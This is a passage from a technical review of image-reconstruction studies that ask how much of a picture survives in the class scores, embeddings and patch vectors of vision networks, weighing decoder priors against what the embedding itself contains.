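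Separating what the embedding contains from what the decoder adds is harder when details are correlated. Suppose that pictures with a colour value above 5 are always brighter on the right, and all others on the left. The decoder can then correctly infer the brighter side from the colour value. In one sense the embedding contains the side, because the colour determines it within this set of pictures. But swapping left and right still leaves the embedding unchanged, so the network is as invariant to mirroring as before. The decoder that coloured grass green from a greyscale edge description probably relied on the same kind of correlation.

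Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give the objection a general form. They compare how often an output looks convincing when it has achieved its target with how often it looks convincing when it has not:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Here $C$ means that the output looks convincing, and $T$ means that it achieves its target. For inversion, $T$ can mean that the embedding records D, and $C$ that the reconstruction shows D correctly. If all pictures are brighter on the left, the reconstruction makes the correct side brighter whether or not the embedding records which side that is. $C$ has probability 1 in both cases, so $\Lambda$ is 1, and a correct reconstruction is no evidence that the embedding records the brighter side.

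Sharper reconstructions do not help separate what the embedding contains from what the decoder adds. Kamitani and Shirakawa appeal to the data-processing inequality, which implies that no later processing can add information about the target to the original data. A better decoder can only lose less of what the embedding contains. The theorem also helps show when information does come from the embedding. If a detail varies from picture to picture, and reconstructions of new pictures match it more often than they would from the prior alone, the extra matches must come from the embedding, because the prior is the same for every picture. A detail that follows the originals over many pictures is therefore much stronger evidence of what the embedding contains than one striking reconstruction.

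### When a detail is missing

A detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the embedding, because the decoder may not extract everything the embedding contains. Teterwak and colleagues argue that earlier researchers wrongly assumed it did when they studied logits. Dosovitskiy and Brox had recovered colours, textures and a rough layout from logits, and published eleven examples. Teterwak and colleagues judge that a person could identify only about half of the objects in those examples, and they attribute this to the decoder rather than the logits.

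To test this, they retrained the older decoder on logits from the classifier that their own decoder used, a ResNet-152 trained on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors). Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions and chose the newer decoder's picture as closer to the original 87.5% of the time. An automatic measure of perceptual difference gave the older decoder a slightly better score (0.309 versus 0.314, where lower is better). Teterwak and colleagues suspect this is because the older decoder had been trained on a very similar measure.

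Both decoders received the same logits, so any difference between their pictures comes from the decoders. If one reliably recovers a detail, the information was available to the other as well. It is harder to tell which details in the better-looking pictures were recovered from the logits. The logits include a score for each dog breed among ImageNet's classes, and BigGAN can generate a convincing dog from a class label alone, so a clear spaniel in the reconstruction may reflect little more than a high score for "spaniel". The colour of the carpet behind the dog would be better evidence of recovery if such details consistently matched the original images.

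Mahendran and Vedaldi compared inversion methods by embedding error instead of appearance. They inverted histograms of oriented gradients for 100 ImageNet pictures. HOGgle, an earlier method that learns the inverse from examples, produced reconstructions whose embeddings differed from the target by an average of 60.1% of the target's size. Mahendran and Vedaldi's own search reduced this to 36.6%, so much of HOGgle's error was avoidable and did not come from the descriptor.

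One can also keep the decoder's design fixed and change the embedding, as Teterwak and colleagues did with three classifiers. They trained all their decoders on the same photographs, so the decoders should have about the same prior, and a detail that appears for only one classifier probably comes from that classifier's logits. But one embedding may be easier for a decoder to learn from than another. For example, scrambling an embedding with a reversible code would lose no information but might still make the reconstructions worse.

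### Shuffled embeddings and unfamiliar pictures

The most direct test of the prior is to give the decoder the wrong embedding and see whether D still appears. Randomly reassigning the small network's embeddings among the pictures would produce reconstructions with the wrong total brightness and colour. But in the set where every picture is brighter on the left, the reconstructions would still be brighter on the left, which would show that this detail comes from the prior.

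In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues ran this test on methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. These methods translate brain activity into the features of an image model, and a diffusion model turns the features into a picture. The researchers shuffled the values at each measurement point in the brain across the test pictures, which should have removed all information about any particular picture. They then followed one method's published procedure of generating five images and keeping the one most similar to the picture the person had seen, and the results were still convincing.

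Choosing the best of several samples makes a lucky match much more likely. In an example with values from Kamitani and Shirakawa, an unrelated output looks right one time in 50. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one looks right is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about one in three. Choosing by similarity to the original also gives the result information about the original that did not pass through the embedding, which violates the second premise of the argument.

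Shirakawa and colleagues also tried a dataset whose test pictures do not share categories with its training pictures. The diffusion-based methods still produced realistic images, but these resembled the originals much less, and even simple geometric shapes were reconstructed as realistic scenes. An older method without a text-to-image model produced faithful reconstructions on both datasets. Brain recordings are noisy and scarce, whereas a classifier always gives the same embedding for a picture and a decoder can train on all of ImageNet. The prior therefore probably has less to fill in when the source is a classifier, but the same tests apply.

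Neukirch and colleagues tried FeatInv on pictures in a different style from ImageNet's. Judging by eye from a few randomly chosen pictures, they found that the reconstructions kept the subject matter but differed from the originals in style more than reconstructions of ordinary photographs do. Some of the match in style on ImageNet pictures may therefore come from the prior.

Teterwak and colleagues also tested their ImageNet classifiers, without retraining anything, on images further from the training data: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs from CIFAR-100. Reconstructions were much better from the classifier trained on adversarial examples than from the standard one. A decoder trained on photographs is unlikely to produce a handwritten 7 on its own, so a recognisable one is good evidence that the logits contain information about its shape.

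A failure on unfamiliar pictures is harder to interpret. Teterwak and colleagues also rotated photographs by 90 degrees, reconstructed them, and rotated the reconstructions upright. Textures such as brush came out fairly well, but animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet, were badly distorted. They leave open whether the classifier failed to encode the sideways animals or the decoder was unable to reconstruct them.

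### Passing the reconstruction back through the network

The re-encoding check passes the reconstruction through the original network and compares the result with the original embedding or class. If the embeddings match exactly, the reconstruction belongs to the pre-image set, and the embedding ignores the combined difference between the original image and the reconstruction. The check is therefore a good test of claims about invariance, but it can't show whether a detail shared by both images came from the embedding or the decoder. In the small network, (3, 1, 2) re-encodes to exactly (4, 2) even when the decoder supplied the brighter side from its prior.

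Neukirch and colleagues re-encoded 10,000 FeatInv reconstructions, ten per ImageNet class, for each of three networks: ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt, and SwinV2, a transformer. The typical cosine similarity between the original embedding and that of the reconstruction was only 0.40 for ResNet-50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.57 for SwinV2, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Agreement on the predicted class was higher. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions whose top class matched the original's. The last two columns concern only the network in that row, and the final column uses images that the diffusion model generated from a class name alone.

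| Embedding from | Classified by ResNet-50 | Classified by ConvNeXt | Classified by SwinV2 | From the averaged embedding | From the class name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63 | 60 | 65 | 22 | 68 |
| ConvNeXt | 72 | 76 | 80 | 18 | 71 |
| SwinV2 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 23 | 72 |

With the spatial grid as input, the networks gave the reconstruction the same class as the original for 63%, 76% and 81% of the pictures. These figures are less impressive next to the class-name column, where the input was a text prompt naming a class and its broader category, for example a tench as a kind of cyprinid. ResNet-50 assigned the requested class to 68% of the pictures made this way, compared with its 63% agreement on the grid reconstructions. The comparison is rough, because the first score uses the requested class and the second uses the network's own prediction for the original, which may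 be wrong. But it shows that a picture can be classified correctly while sharing nothing with the original except its class.

The averaged embedding led to class agreement of only 18% to 23%. The average still contains the class, because these networks compute their class scores from it. A reconstruction with the right averaged embedding would therefore get the right class every time, so the low agreement must come from the inversion. FeatInv was designed for grids, but for this test it received the same numbers at every position. Neukirch and colleagues consider these reconstructions too unreliable for studying a network's structure.

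In the cross-model results, all three networks classify the reconstructions about equally well, with differences of at most 8 percentage points within a row, so the reconstructions are not patterns that only the source network recognizes. Label agreement is therefore not a good test of whether a reconstruction captures what is particular to the source network. ResNet-50 agreed with the original prediction more often on reconstructions from SwinV2 (77%) than on those from its own embedding (63%). The source embedding affects agreement more than the choice of classifying network, with differences of 14 to 19 points within each of the first three columns. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet-50 and the newer networks mainly to the embeddings themselves, but the networks also took inputs of different sizes, from 224 to 384 pixels a side, which may account for some of it.

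### Different embeddings, same picture

Dissimilar embeddings can lead to similar reconstructions. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured how far an embedding can move before the picture can no longer be recovered from it. They added random noise to the embeddings of 64 ImageNet pictures and searched for images that matched the noisy versions. They measured distance as one minus the correlation, and counted a picture as recovered if the reconstruction's pixels came within 0.1 of the original.

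In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, they could recover pictures even when the embedding was 0.7 away from the original. At that distance the correlation is 0.3, and by their formula the noise has about ten times the variance of the embedding. The average distance at which recovery still worked was 0.81 in the first layer and 0.73 in an early-middle layer, but 0.40 in a later layer and 0.11 near the end of the convolutional layers. The last two figures varied a lot between pictures.

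These searches used an untrained image-generating network as their prior. Its structure alone favours smooth images, so it could have removed some of the noise. To test this, Onoo and colleagues added noise directly to the pictures and had the same generator remove it without VGG19. This worked only up to a distance of 0.32, so the prior cannot explain the results in the lower layers, although it might explain the small value in the deepest one. They also searched over pixels without the generator and report that their findings held.

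Redundancy is the likely reason that the search can return nearly the same picture from a very noisy embedding. Imagine a network that copies a single brightness value of 4 into 100 places. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to each copy, the input that fits best is the average of the 100 numbers, which will usually be within about 0.3 of 4. Later layers receive the noisy numbers themselves, so they may respond to differences that the search removes.

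When the reconstructions of two groups of images, such as correctly and incorrectly classified ones, look equally faithful, the embeddings may still differ in ways that affect the classification. The result is limited evidence for this, because real images may never produce embeddings like the noisy ones, and the effect was weak in the deepest layers tested. But a decoder with a strong prior could hide differences in deep layers too, by returning the same typical picture for several embeddings. Re-encoding that picture can reveal the problem, because it has only one embedding at a given layer and so cannot exactly match several different ones.

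### One layer at a time

Reconstructing the whole image from a deep layer also makes it hard to tell where a detail was lost. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) argue that such a reconstruction mixes the effects of every layer up to that one with the decoder's prior. They instead ask how much of a layer's input can be recovered from its output.

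They do this for one small patch of the input at a time. In one group of ResNet-50 layers, for example, the filters read a patch of 1,152 numbers and produce 128 numbers from it. Spiridonov and colleagues collected such patches from 40,000 images for each layer and fitted a linear decoder that predicts the patch $X$ from the output. They scored its predictions $\hat{X}$ on patches from 8,000 other images:

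$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X, \hat{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error and the denominator is the variance of the patches. A decoder that always returned the average patch would score 0, so the measure already discounts the simplest kind of prior. The score still depends on the inputs as well as on the layer. If the three inputs of the small network varied independently and by the same amount, a decoder could recover the colour fully and half the variance of left and right, for an $R^2$ of two thirds. If left were always exactly 2 more than right, $R^2$ would be 1, although the layer would do the same addition.

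Spiridonov and colleagues tested nine ImageNet networks. In seven of them, recoverability in layers with filters wider than one position fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. The number of independent directions that account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of outputs, predicted recoverability better than depth did. The higher this ratio, the less they could recover. Four ResNet-50 layers of the same shape had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the inputs to the second varied in about half as many directions as the inputs to the others.

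They then replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while keeping its inputs the same. On average, inputs were recovered slightly less well with the trained weights in 10 of 13 networks, which included four trained on CIFAR pictures. The difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. If training had taught the layers to preserve their inputs, the trained weights should have done better. Whether a layer's input can be recovered therefore depends mostly on the layer's shape and the variety of its inputs, and is little evidence of what the network has learned to preserve.

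These scores are lower bounds, since more powerful decoders recovered more in layers that compress their input. But a powerful decoder may also fit meaningless patterns. When Spiridonov and colleagues paired outputs with the wrong patches, the two larger kinds of decoder reached an average $R^2$ of 0.11 and 0.12, so low scores from those decoders are weak evidence that a layer preserves information. The method also treats each patch separately, although neighbouring patches usually overlap and the outputs at several positions together may retain information that no single output does. And because the layers' scores do not combine into a score for the whole network, the method can find layers that lose information but cannot show what information about the photograph remains at the end of the network.

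### Information that the classifier does not use

Even when a detail is clearly in the embedding, the classifier may not use it. For example, the network computes its class scores from the average of FeatInv's grid over all positions, so rearranging those positions would change the reconstruction but not the class scores.

Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the softmax output unchanged. Teterwak and colleagues added such constants and reconstructed images from the shifted logits, using the same random noise each time. For the classifier trained on adversarial examples, the shifts mainly changed contrast and sharpness. They also changed shapes slightly, and in one hockey scene three players merged into one. The shifted logits may be unlike any in the decoder's training data, so this result alone does not show that real logits encode contrast in this way. The team therefore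 brightened real images and found the constant that best turned the new logits back into the original ones. As brightness increased, this constant rose for the adversarially trained classifier, but for the standard one it rose and then fell.

So at least some information about brightness survives, as the small network's colour value did. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how the network learns. Onoo and colleagues define representation by what someone can recover, so they would count brightness as part of what the logits represent. A definition based on what later stages of the network use would exclude it.

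The logits can also contain the same detail both in a form that softmax cancels and in a form that affects the probabilities. When Teterwak and colleagues multiplied all logits by a constant instead, the pictures from the adversarially trained classifier again changed in contrast and sharpness. Multiplication does change the probabilities. For example, doubling the small network's logits from (6, 5) to (12, 10) raises the probability of class A from 0.73 to 0.88. A blurry, low-contrast picture may therefore make this classifier less confident.

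## How much of an image survives in class scores and embeddings

Teterwak and colleagues decoded the logits of three ImageNet classifiers. Two are ResNet-152 networks. The standard one learned from ordinary pictures, while the robust one learned from adversarial examples so that small changes to a picture would not change its answer. The third, Inception-V3, is also a standard classifier but has a different convolutional design.

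### What the reconstructions keep

The main examples are test pictures drawn at random from those that all the classifiers labelled correctly. The reconstructions generally kept the original's colours, textures, background and rough layout. They often changed the exact positions of objects, the finer details of the background, and the number of objects of one kind, such as the players in a hockey scene. Some were mirror images of the original.

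A decoder can draw a typical object from the class alone, so the reconstructed colours and backgrounds are better evidence of what the logits contain than the objects are. But even a background may follow from the class, as pictures of reef fish nearly always show water. Comparing classifiers is therefore more informative than any single example.

The robust ResNet's reconstructions matched the originals best. For example, they showed a cello and a small animal on someone's skin more clearly than the standard ResNet's did. Inception's reconstructions often looked more like real photographs than the standard ResNet's, but less like the originals. Teterwak and colleagues call them more stereotypical. A decoder would produce such images if it got less information from the logits and relied more on its prior.

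The four people who compared the two decoders also compared the classifiers, again with 64 pictures per comparison. The table shows their choices and the average distance from the original on LPIPS, the automatic measure from the previous section (lower is better).

| Comparison | People's choices | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder or Dosovitskiy and Brox's, both on the robust ResNet | 87.5% to 12.5% | 0.3138 and 0.3092 |
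| Robust or standard ResNet, new decoder | 76.5% to 23.5% | 0.3138 and 0.3755 |
| Standard ResNet or Inception, new decoder | 52.7% to 47.3% | 0.3755 and 0.3881 |

LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both pictures through a trained image network and compares the results at several layers:

$$d(x, \hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left( y^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw} \right) \right\rVert^2$$

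Here $y^l_{hw}$ is the list of channel values that layer $l$ computes at position $(h, w)$, rescaled to length 1, and $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions. The LPIPS weights $w_l$, which make some channels count for more than others, were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original.

LPIPS ranks reconstructions differently from people only when comparing the two decoders. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder was trained with a feature loss, which probably gives it an advantage on LPIPS. In the other two comparisons, where the rankings match, every reconstruction comes from the new decoder, so neither side has this advantage.

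The preference for ResNet over Inception, at 2.7 percentage points above half, is too small to mean much. Four people judging 64 pictures make 256 choices, and if they chose at random, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 256}$, or 3.1 points. That figure overstates the precision, because the four people judged the same pictures. If they always agreed, there would be only 64 independent choices and the standard error would be 6.3 points. Even then, the preference for the robust ResNet, at 26.5 points above half, would be more than four standard errors from chance.

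Teterwak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that architecture matters. They suggest that ResNet's shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry low-level information forward. The LPIPS distances support their conclusion, but they are reported without any measure of spread, and the comparison includes only one network of each kind. They were also surprised that the ResNet kept more of the detail that classification doesn't need, because it is a much better classifier than Inception.

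### Why robust classifiers are easier to invert

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found that robust classifiers give better reconstructions, using a search instead of a decoder. Their robust networks learn by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right].$$

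For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, the inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. Standard training omits the inner step.

They inverted the last embedding before the logits in a ResNet-50, and left out the regulariser that Mahendran and Vedaldi had needed. The search starts from one photograph, $x_1$, and tries to match the embedding of another, $x_2$:

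$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With a standard network, the search found a picture whose embedding nearly matched that of $x_2$, but the picture often still looked like $x_1$. With a robust network, the picture came to resemble $x_2$ whichever photograph the search started from, and also when it started from random noise.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this result follows trivially from the robust network's training, which stops small perturbations from having much effect. They limited how far the search could move from its starting picture. The search could get close to the target embedding without going far in the standard network, but in the robust network it could do so only when the limit was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. The training therefore affects the network well beyond the perturbations it covered. When the limit was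 too tight for a good match, some recognisable features of the target still appeared.

Since this search has no natural-image prior, the recognisable objects must come from the network. The robust embedding may contain more information about the picture, or its gradients may lead the search to a more natural-looking member of the pre-image set. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder also did better with the robust network, without using the classifier's gradients, which supports the first explanation. However, robust logits may also be easier to decode, and the two explanations could both be true. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas Gomez, 2022) later used robust features as a prior for reconstructing photorealistic pictures.

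A standard network's embedding retains a good deal of the picture, even though a plain search gives poor results. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder recovered a good deal from a standard ResNet's logits, which are computed from the embedding and so cannot contain any image information that it lacks. The pre-image set of a standard embedding probably includes the original photograph along with a great many odd images, and a search with no natural-image prior stops at whichever it reaches first.

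Robust classifiers also encode pictures unlike those they were trained on. Engstrom and colleagues inverted pictures from classes absent from the training data, and even structured random patterns, and the results consistently resembled the targets. Similarly, Teterwak and colleagues' robust ResNet gave better reconstructions than the standard one on CIFAR-100, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). ImageNet has no classes for digits, so the shape of a 7 has to survive in a combination of scores for things like dogs and fire engines. The evidence is a set of example pictures without a numerical score. Teterwak and colleagues connect it with a 2020 finding by Salman and colleagues that robust classifiers are a better starting point for learning new image tasks.

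### Changing the logits by hand

Teterwak and colleagues also altered the logits before decoding them. As the previous section described, adding the same constant to every logit mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's reconstructions, even though softmax cancels the constant. The constants ran from −0.30 to 0.30 for the robust network but only from −0.1 to 0.1 for the standard one, whose reconstructions lost their meaningful content under larger shifts. Within this narrower range, positive shifts changed some colours and large negative shifts suppressed content. Teterwak and colleagues describe the effect as much less pronounced in the standard network, but they tested that network over a range only a third as wide.

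Teterwak and colleagues attribute the link between the constant and the picture to a side effect of training. One possible source is the way the last layer learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero. If the small network from earlier sections gives class A a probability of 0.73 and the label is A, the gradient is −0.27 for A and 0.27 for B, so training raises A's logit exactly as much as it lowers B's.

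Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last embedding. Because the gradients cancel, ordinary gradient descent on this loss never changes the average of these weights over the classes. The average keeps its random starting values, apart from the gradual shrinking that most training recipes apply to all weights, so the average logit is a random mixture of the numbers in the embedding. If the embedding varies with brightness or contrast, the average logit will usually vary too, and a decoder can learn to use it.

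For the robust network, multiplying every logit by a constant between about 0.5 and 2 also changed almost nothing in the reconstructed image except contrast and sharpness. The image's content therefore seems to depend on the ratios among the logits, not their overall size. For the standard network, scaling changed the content slightly too; in one example, a coral reef changed shape.

A test on real pictures doesn't fit this account well. Teterwak and colleagues sharpened and blurred pictures, computed the new logits, and looked for the number they should multiply these by to best match the original logits. If the robust network gives larger logits for sharper pictures, that number should fall as sharpness increases, but they report that it rose. The paper may state the formula the wrong way round. If it doesn't, the decoder's response to enlarged logits differs from what sharpening does to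 the classifier.

Teterwak and colleagues also added independent random noise, with a variance of 0.55, to each logit. Reconstructions from the robust network changed, but you could still tell which came from the same picture. Those from the standard network changed much more. They infer that the standard network places the logits of different pictures closer together, so the same noise moves a picture further relative to its neighbours.

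To check this, they picked ten classes at random, averaged the logits of each class, and measured how far individual pictures lay from their class average. The mean distance was 42.33 for the standard network and 43.78 for the robust one. This difference of about 3%, given without a measure of spread, is too small to explain what happened to the pictures. Noise with a variance of 0.55 in each of 1,000 logits moves the whole list by about $\sqrt{550}$, or 23, which is 55% of the mean distance in the standard network and 54% in the robust one. Relative to this distance, both networks received almost the same amount of noise. The check also leaves out the distance between class averages, which is needed to tell whether pictures of different classes lie close together.

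A more plausible explanation is that standard logits encode some details in very small differences. Noise of the same size in every direction would mask them, even if the average distance from the class mean stayed the same.

Finally, they moved in equal steps from the logits of one picture to those of another. Every step gave a natural-looking picture in both networks, and the sequence was smoother in the robust one. The natural look is weak evidence about the logits, because the decoder's adversarial loss rewards realistic pictures whatever the input. Engstrom and colleagues did the same with embeddings, using a search without such a loss. In the robust network, the pictures in between were still plausible and did not look like two photographs overlaid, as they would if their pixels had been averaged.

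### Neural collapse and the detail that remains

There is a reason to expect much less to survive. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network has learned to classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the probability of the right class can always move closer to 1. They found that the last embedding then converges towards a very simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse and define by four properties:

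1. The embeddings of all training pictures in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, converge to equal lengths and to equal angles with one another, and these angles are as wide as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so three classes form an equilateral triangle.
3. The last layer's weights for each class converge to the direction of that class's mean.
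4. The network's answer converges to the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues observed this on seven datasets in three families of convolutional networks, including a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. If collapse were complete, all the training pictures of goldfish would share one embedding and therefore one set of logits. A decoder could learn what goldfish usually look like but could not tell one of these pictures from another.

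Teterwak and colleagues' results rule out complete collapse in their classifiers, even on training pictures, the kind on which Papyan and colleagues measured collapse. The published reconstructions are of test pictures, but the decoder learned from the logits of training pictures. If these logits had been identical within each class, the decoder could not have learned to recover the colour of a particular background. How far collapse went in these classifiers is unknown. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 passes through ImageNet without data augmentation, which makes it easier for a network to fit its training pictures perfectly. A network that stops training earlier, or sees each picture in many altered versions, may collapse less.

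Even advanced collapse can leave a lot of information in an embedding. Suppose the embedding is a single number that averages 10 for dogs and −10 for cats, and that every black dog gives 10.01 and every white dog 9.99. If cats vary by the same amount, the variance within classes is 0.0001 and the variance between them is 100, a ratio of one in a million. By the usual measure the classes have collapsed, yet a decoder that receives the exact number can always tell a black dog from a white one. Adding noise with a variance of 0.55 would make this impossible but would hardly affect the decoder's ability to tell dogs from cats.

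Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that real networks retain this kind of fine structure. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five resulting labels, which did not distinguish an aeroplane from a dog. The network's embeddings collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

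To measure how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and used a clustering program to divide each of the five groups in two, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the full embeddings, using the ten clusters as labels. The classifier identified the original classes of test pictures with over 93% accuracy, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They used the true labels only to match the clusters to class names, because clustering does not name the groups it finds.

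The embeddings also reflected the structure of the pictures earlier in training than that of the labels. At one stage they formed ten clusters, although the network had only five labels to learn. Ten clusters also formed when Yang and colleagues randomly split each class in two, giving 20 labels. So networks may first separate pictures by how they look, and later training may shrink the differences that the labels don't require without removing them.

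But a VGG network, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections, showed no such structure on the merged classes. The structure also depends on how similar the merged classes are. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 natural groups, a ResNet-18 trained on the groups separated buses from bicycles but mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. It is unclear how far collapse extends to new pictures. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran that found it only in training data, and one by Galanti, György and Hutter that found it in test data as well.

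Their experiment concerns the last embedding, and some of its fine structure may never reach the logits. A ResNet-152 computes 1,000 logits from an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so the embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits. But a decoder can recover backgrounds from the logits, so some of the detail does reach them.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that even a single channel in a classifier's deepest layers retains the layout of the whole scene. The method sends one channel's values backwards through the network, using the network's derivatives at the original picture. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, the combined result from all channels had an LPIPS distance of 0.43 from the original, compared with 0.89 for Dosovitskiy and Brox's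 pixel-loss decoder. But these derivatives depend on which units in every earlier layer responded to the picture, so the layout could come from the derivatives instead of the channel. This breaks the requirement that the embedding be the only source of information about the picture, and Shu's reconstructions are therefore not evidence of what one channel contains.

### Encoders with a vector for every patch

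Many recent vision systems use vectors, or lists of numbers, from a vision transformer rather than class scores. The transformer divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. These networks usually train on tasks other than naming a class. DINOv2 learns without labels by making its descriptions of different views of the same picture agree. SigLIP2 learns mainly by matching pictures with text, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in missing patches.

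In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept such encoders frozen and trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures from their patch vectors. They wanted a better space in which to run diffusion models, though others had assumed that such encoders discard too much detail for this. The decoder's loss combines pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss. The table compares three encoders with SD-VAE, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained specifically to reconstruct pictures.

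| Encoder | Reconstruction distance (rFID, lower is better) | ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three encoders gave better reconstructions than SD-VAE, which was trained to reconstruct images. MAE did best, which makes sense because it was trained to restore pixels, although its embedding is the least useful of the three for classification. A larger decoder also helped, lowering the distance from 0.58 to 0.49 with DINOv2.

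The distance in the table, rFID, compares the average and spread of an Inception network's features across all the originals with those across all the reconstructions. It doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so perfect copies of the originals in shuffled order would still score 0. A good score therefore shows mainly that the reconstructions look like real photographs as a group.

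These results are also weak evidence about class scores, because the decoder receives far more than class scores would give it. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the encoders in the table produce 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, exactly as many as the picture has colour values. Each vector also belongs to a known place in the picture, so the decoder doesn't have to work out the layout. A ResNet's logits are a single list of 1,000 numbers for the whole picture, with no positions.

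Even patch vectors lose a fair amount of detail by the last layer. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, compared the last layer of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with the sum of its last 23 layers, which has the same size. The sum lowered rFID from 0.60 to 0.18 and raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 18.9 to 27.0 decibels. This means the typical pixel error fell from about 11% of the full brightness range to about 4%. Accuracy in a linear classification test hardly changed, going from 85.4% to 85.2%. Earlier layers evidently keep fine detail that the last layer loses or makes hard to recover.

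The training task also affects how much of an image survives. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares SigLIP2 with its predecessor, SigLIP, which has the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained on other tasks, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of the picture. For each encoder, the researchers trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs using squared pixel error, then measured how similar its reconstructions of other photographs were to the originals.

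SigLIP2 scored higher than SigLIP at all four picture sizes tested, from 224 to 512 pixels a side. The differences were statistically significant, though with 1,000 pictures per test even a small difference can be. The tests measured similarity using embeddings from either SigLIP2 or CLIP, an older network that also matches pictures with text. The SigLIP2 measure might be biased towards reconstructions from its own family, but the CLIP measure gave the same ranking. The extra training tasks are the most likely cause of SigLIP2's higher scores but may not be the only one, because SigLIP learned from English text and SigLIP2 from many languages. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) extends the approach to several other encoders and also reports better reconstructions with image-centred training tasks and higher resolution.

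Allakhverdov and colleagues also examined how the embedding records colour. From 1,024 pictures they estimated a single matrix that maps each patch vector of a picture to the corresponding vector for the same picture with red and blue swapped. They required the matrix to preserve lengths and angles, and to restore the original vector when applied twice. When they applied it to the patch vectors of new pictures, the reconstructions had red and blue swapped, and were nearly identical to reconstructions from pictures whose red and blue pixel values had been swapped. In Lenc and Vedaldi's terms, the embedding is approximately equivariant to this change of colour, because a simple linear map can change the colours it records.

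They also fitted a linear map from the embeddings of greyscale pictures to those of colour pictures. It coloured skin, grass and sky reliably, because these have predictable colours. The map drew the missing colours from regularities in the pictures used to fit it, much as a decoder did when it coloured grass from edge directions alone.

Some transformers have a few extra vectors, called registers, that don't belong to any patch and can collect information about the whole picture. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained decoders on all the patch vectors of DINOv2 and DINOv3, with and without each model's four registers. Adding the registers lowered rFID from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3, and improved pixel accuracy by about 0.24 decibels for both. In a separate comparison with DINOv2, a little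 over two fifths of the reduction in squared pixel error came from getting the average colour right.

The patch vectors may well contain the average colour too, in a form that is harder to extract. Drexlin and colleagues predicted the average colour with a linear model, which explained 57% of the variance using all the patch vectors and 66% with the registers added. They also swapped in registers from a version of the picture with altered colours, leaving the patch vectors unchanged. The average colour of the reconstruction moved towards the altered version, so the decoder uses the registers for colour.

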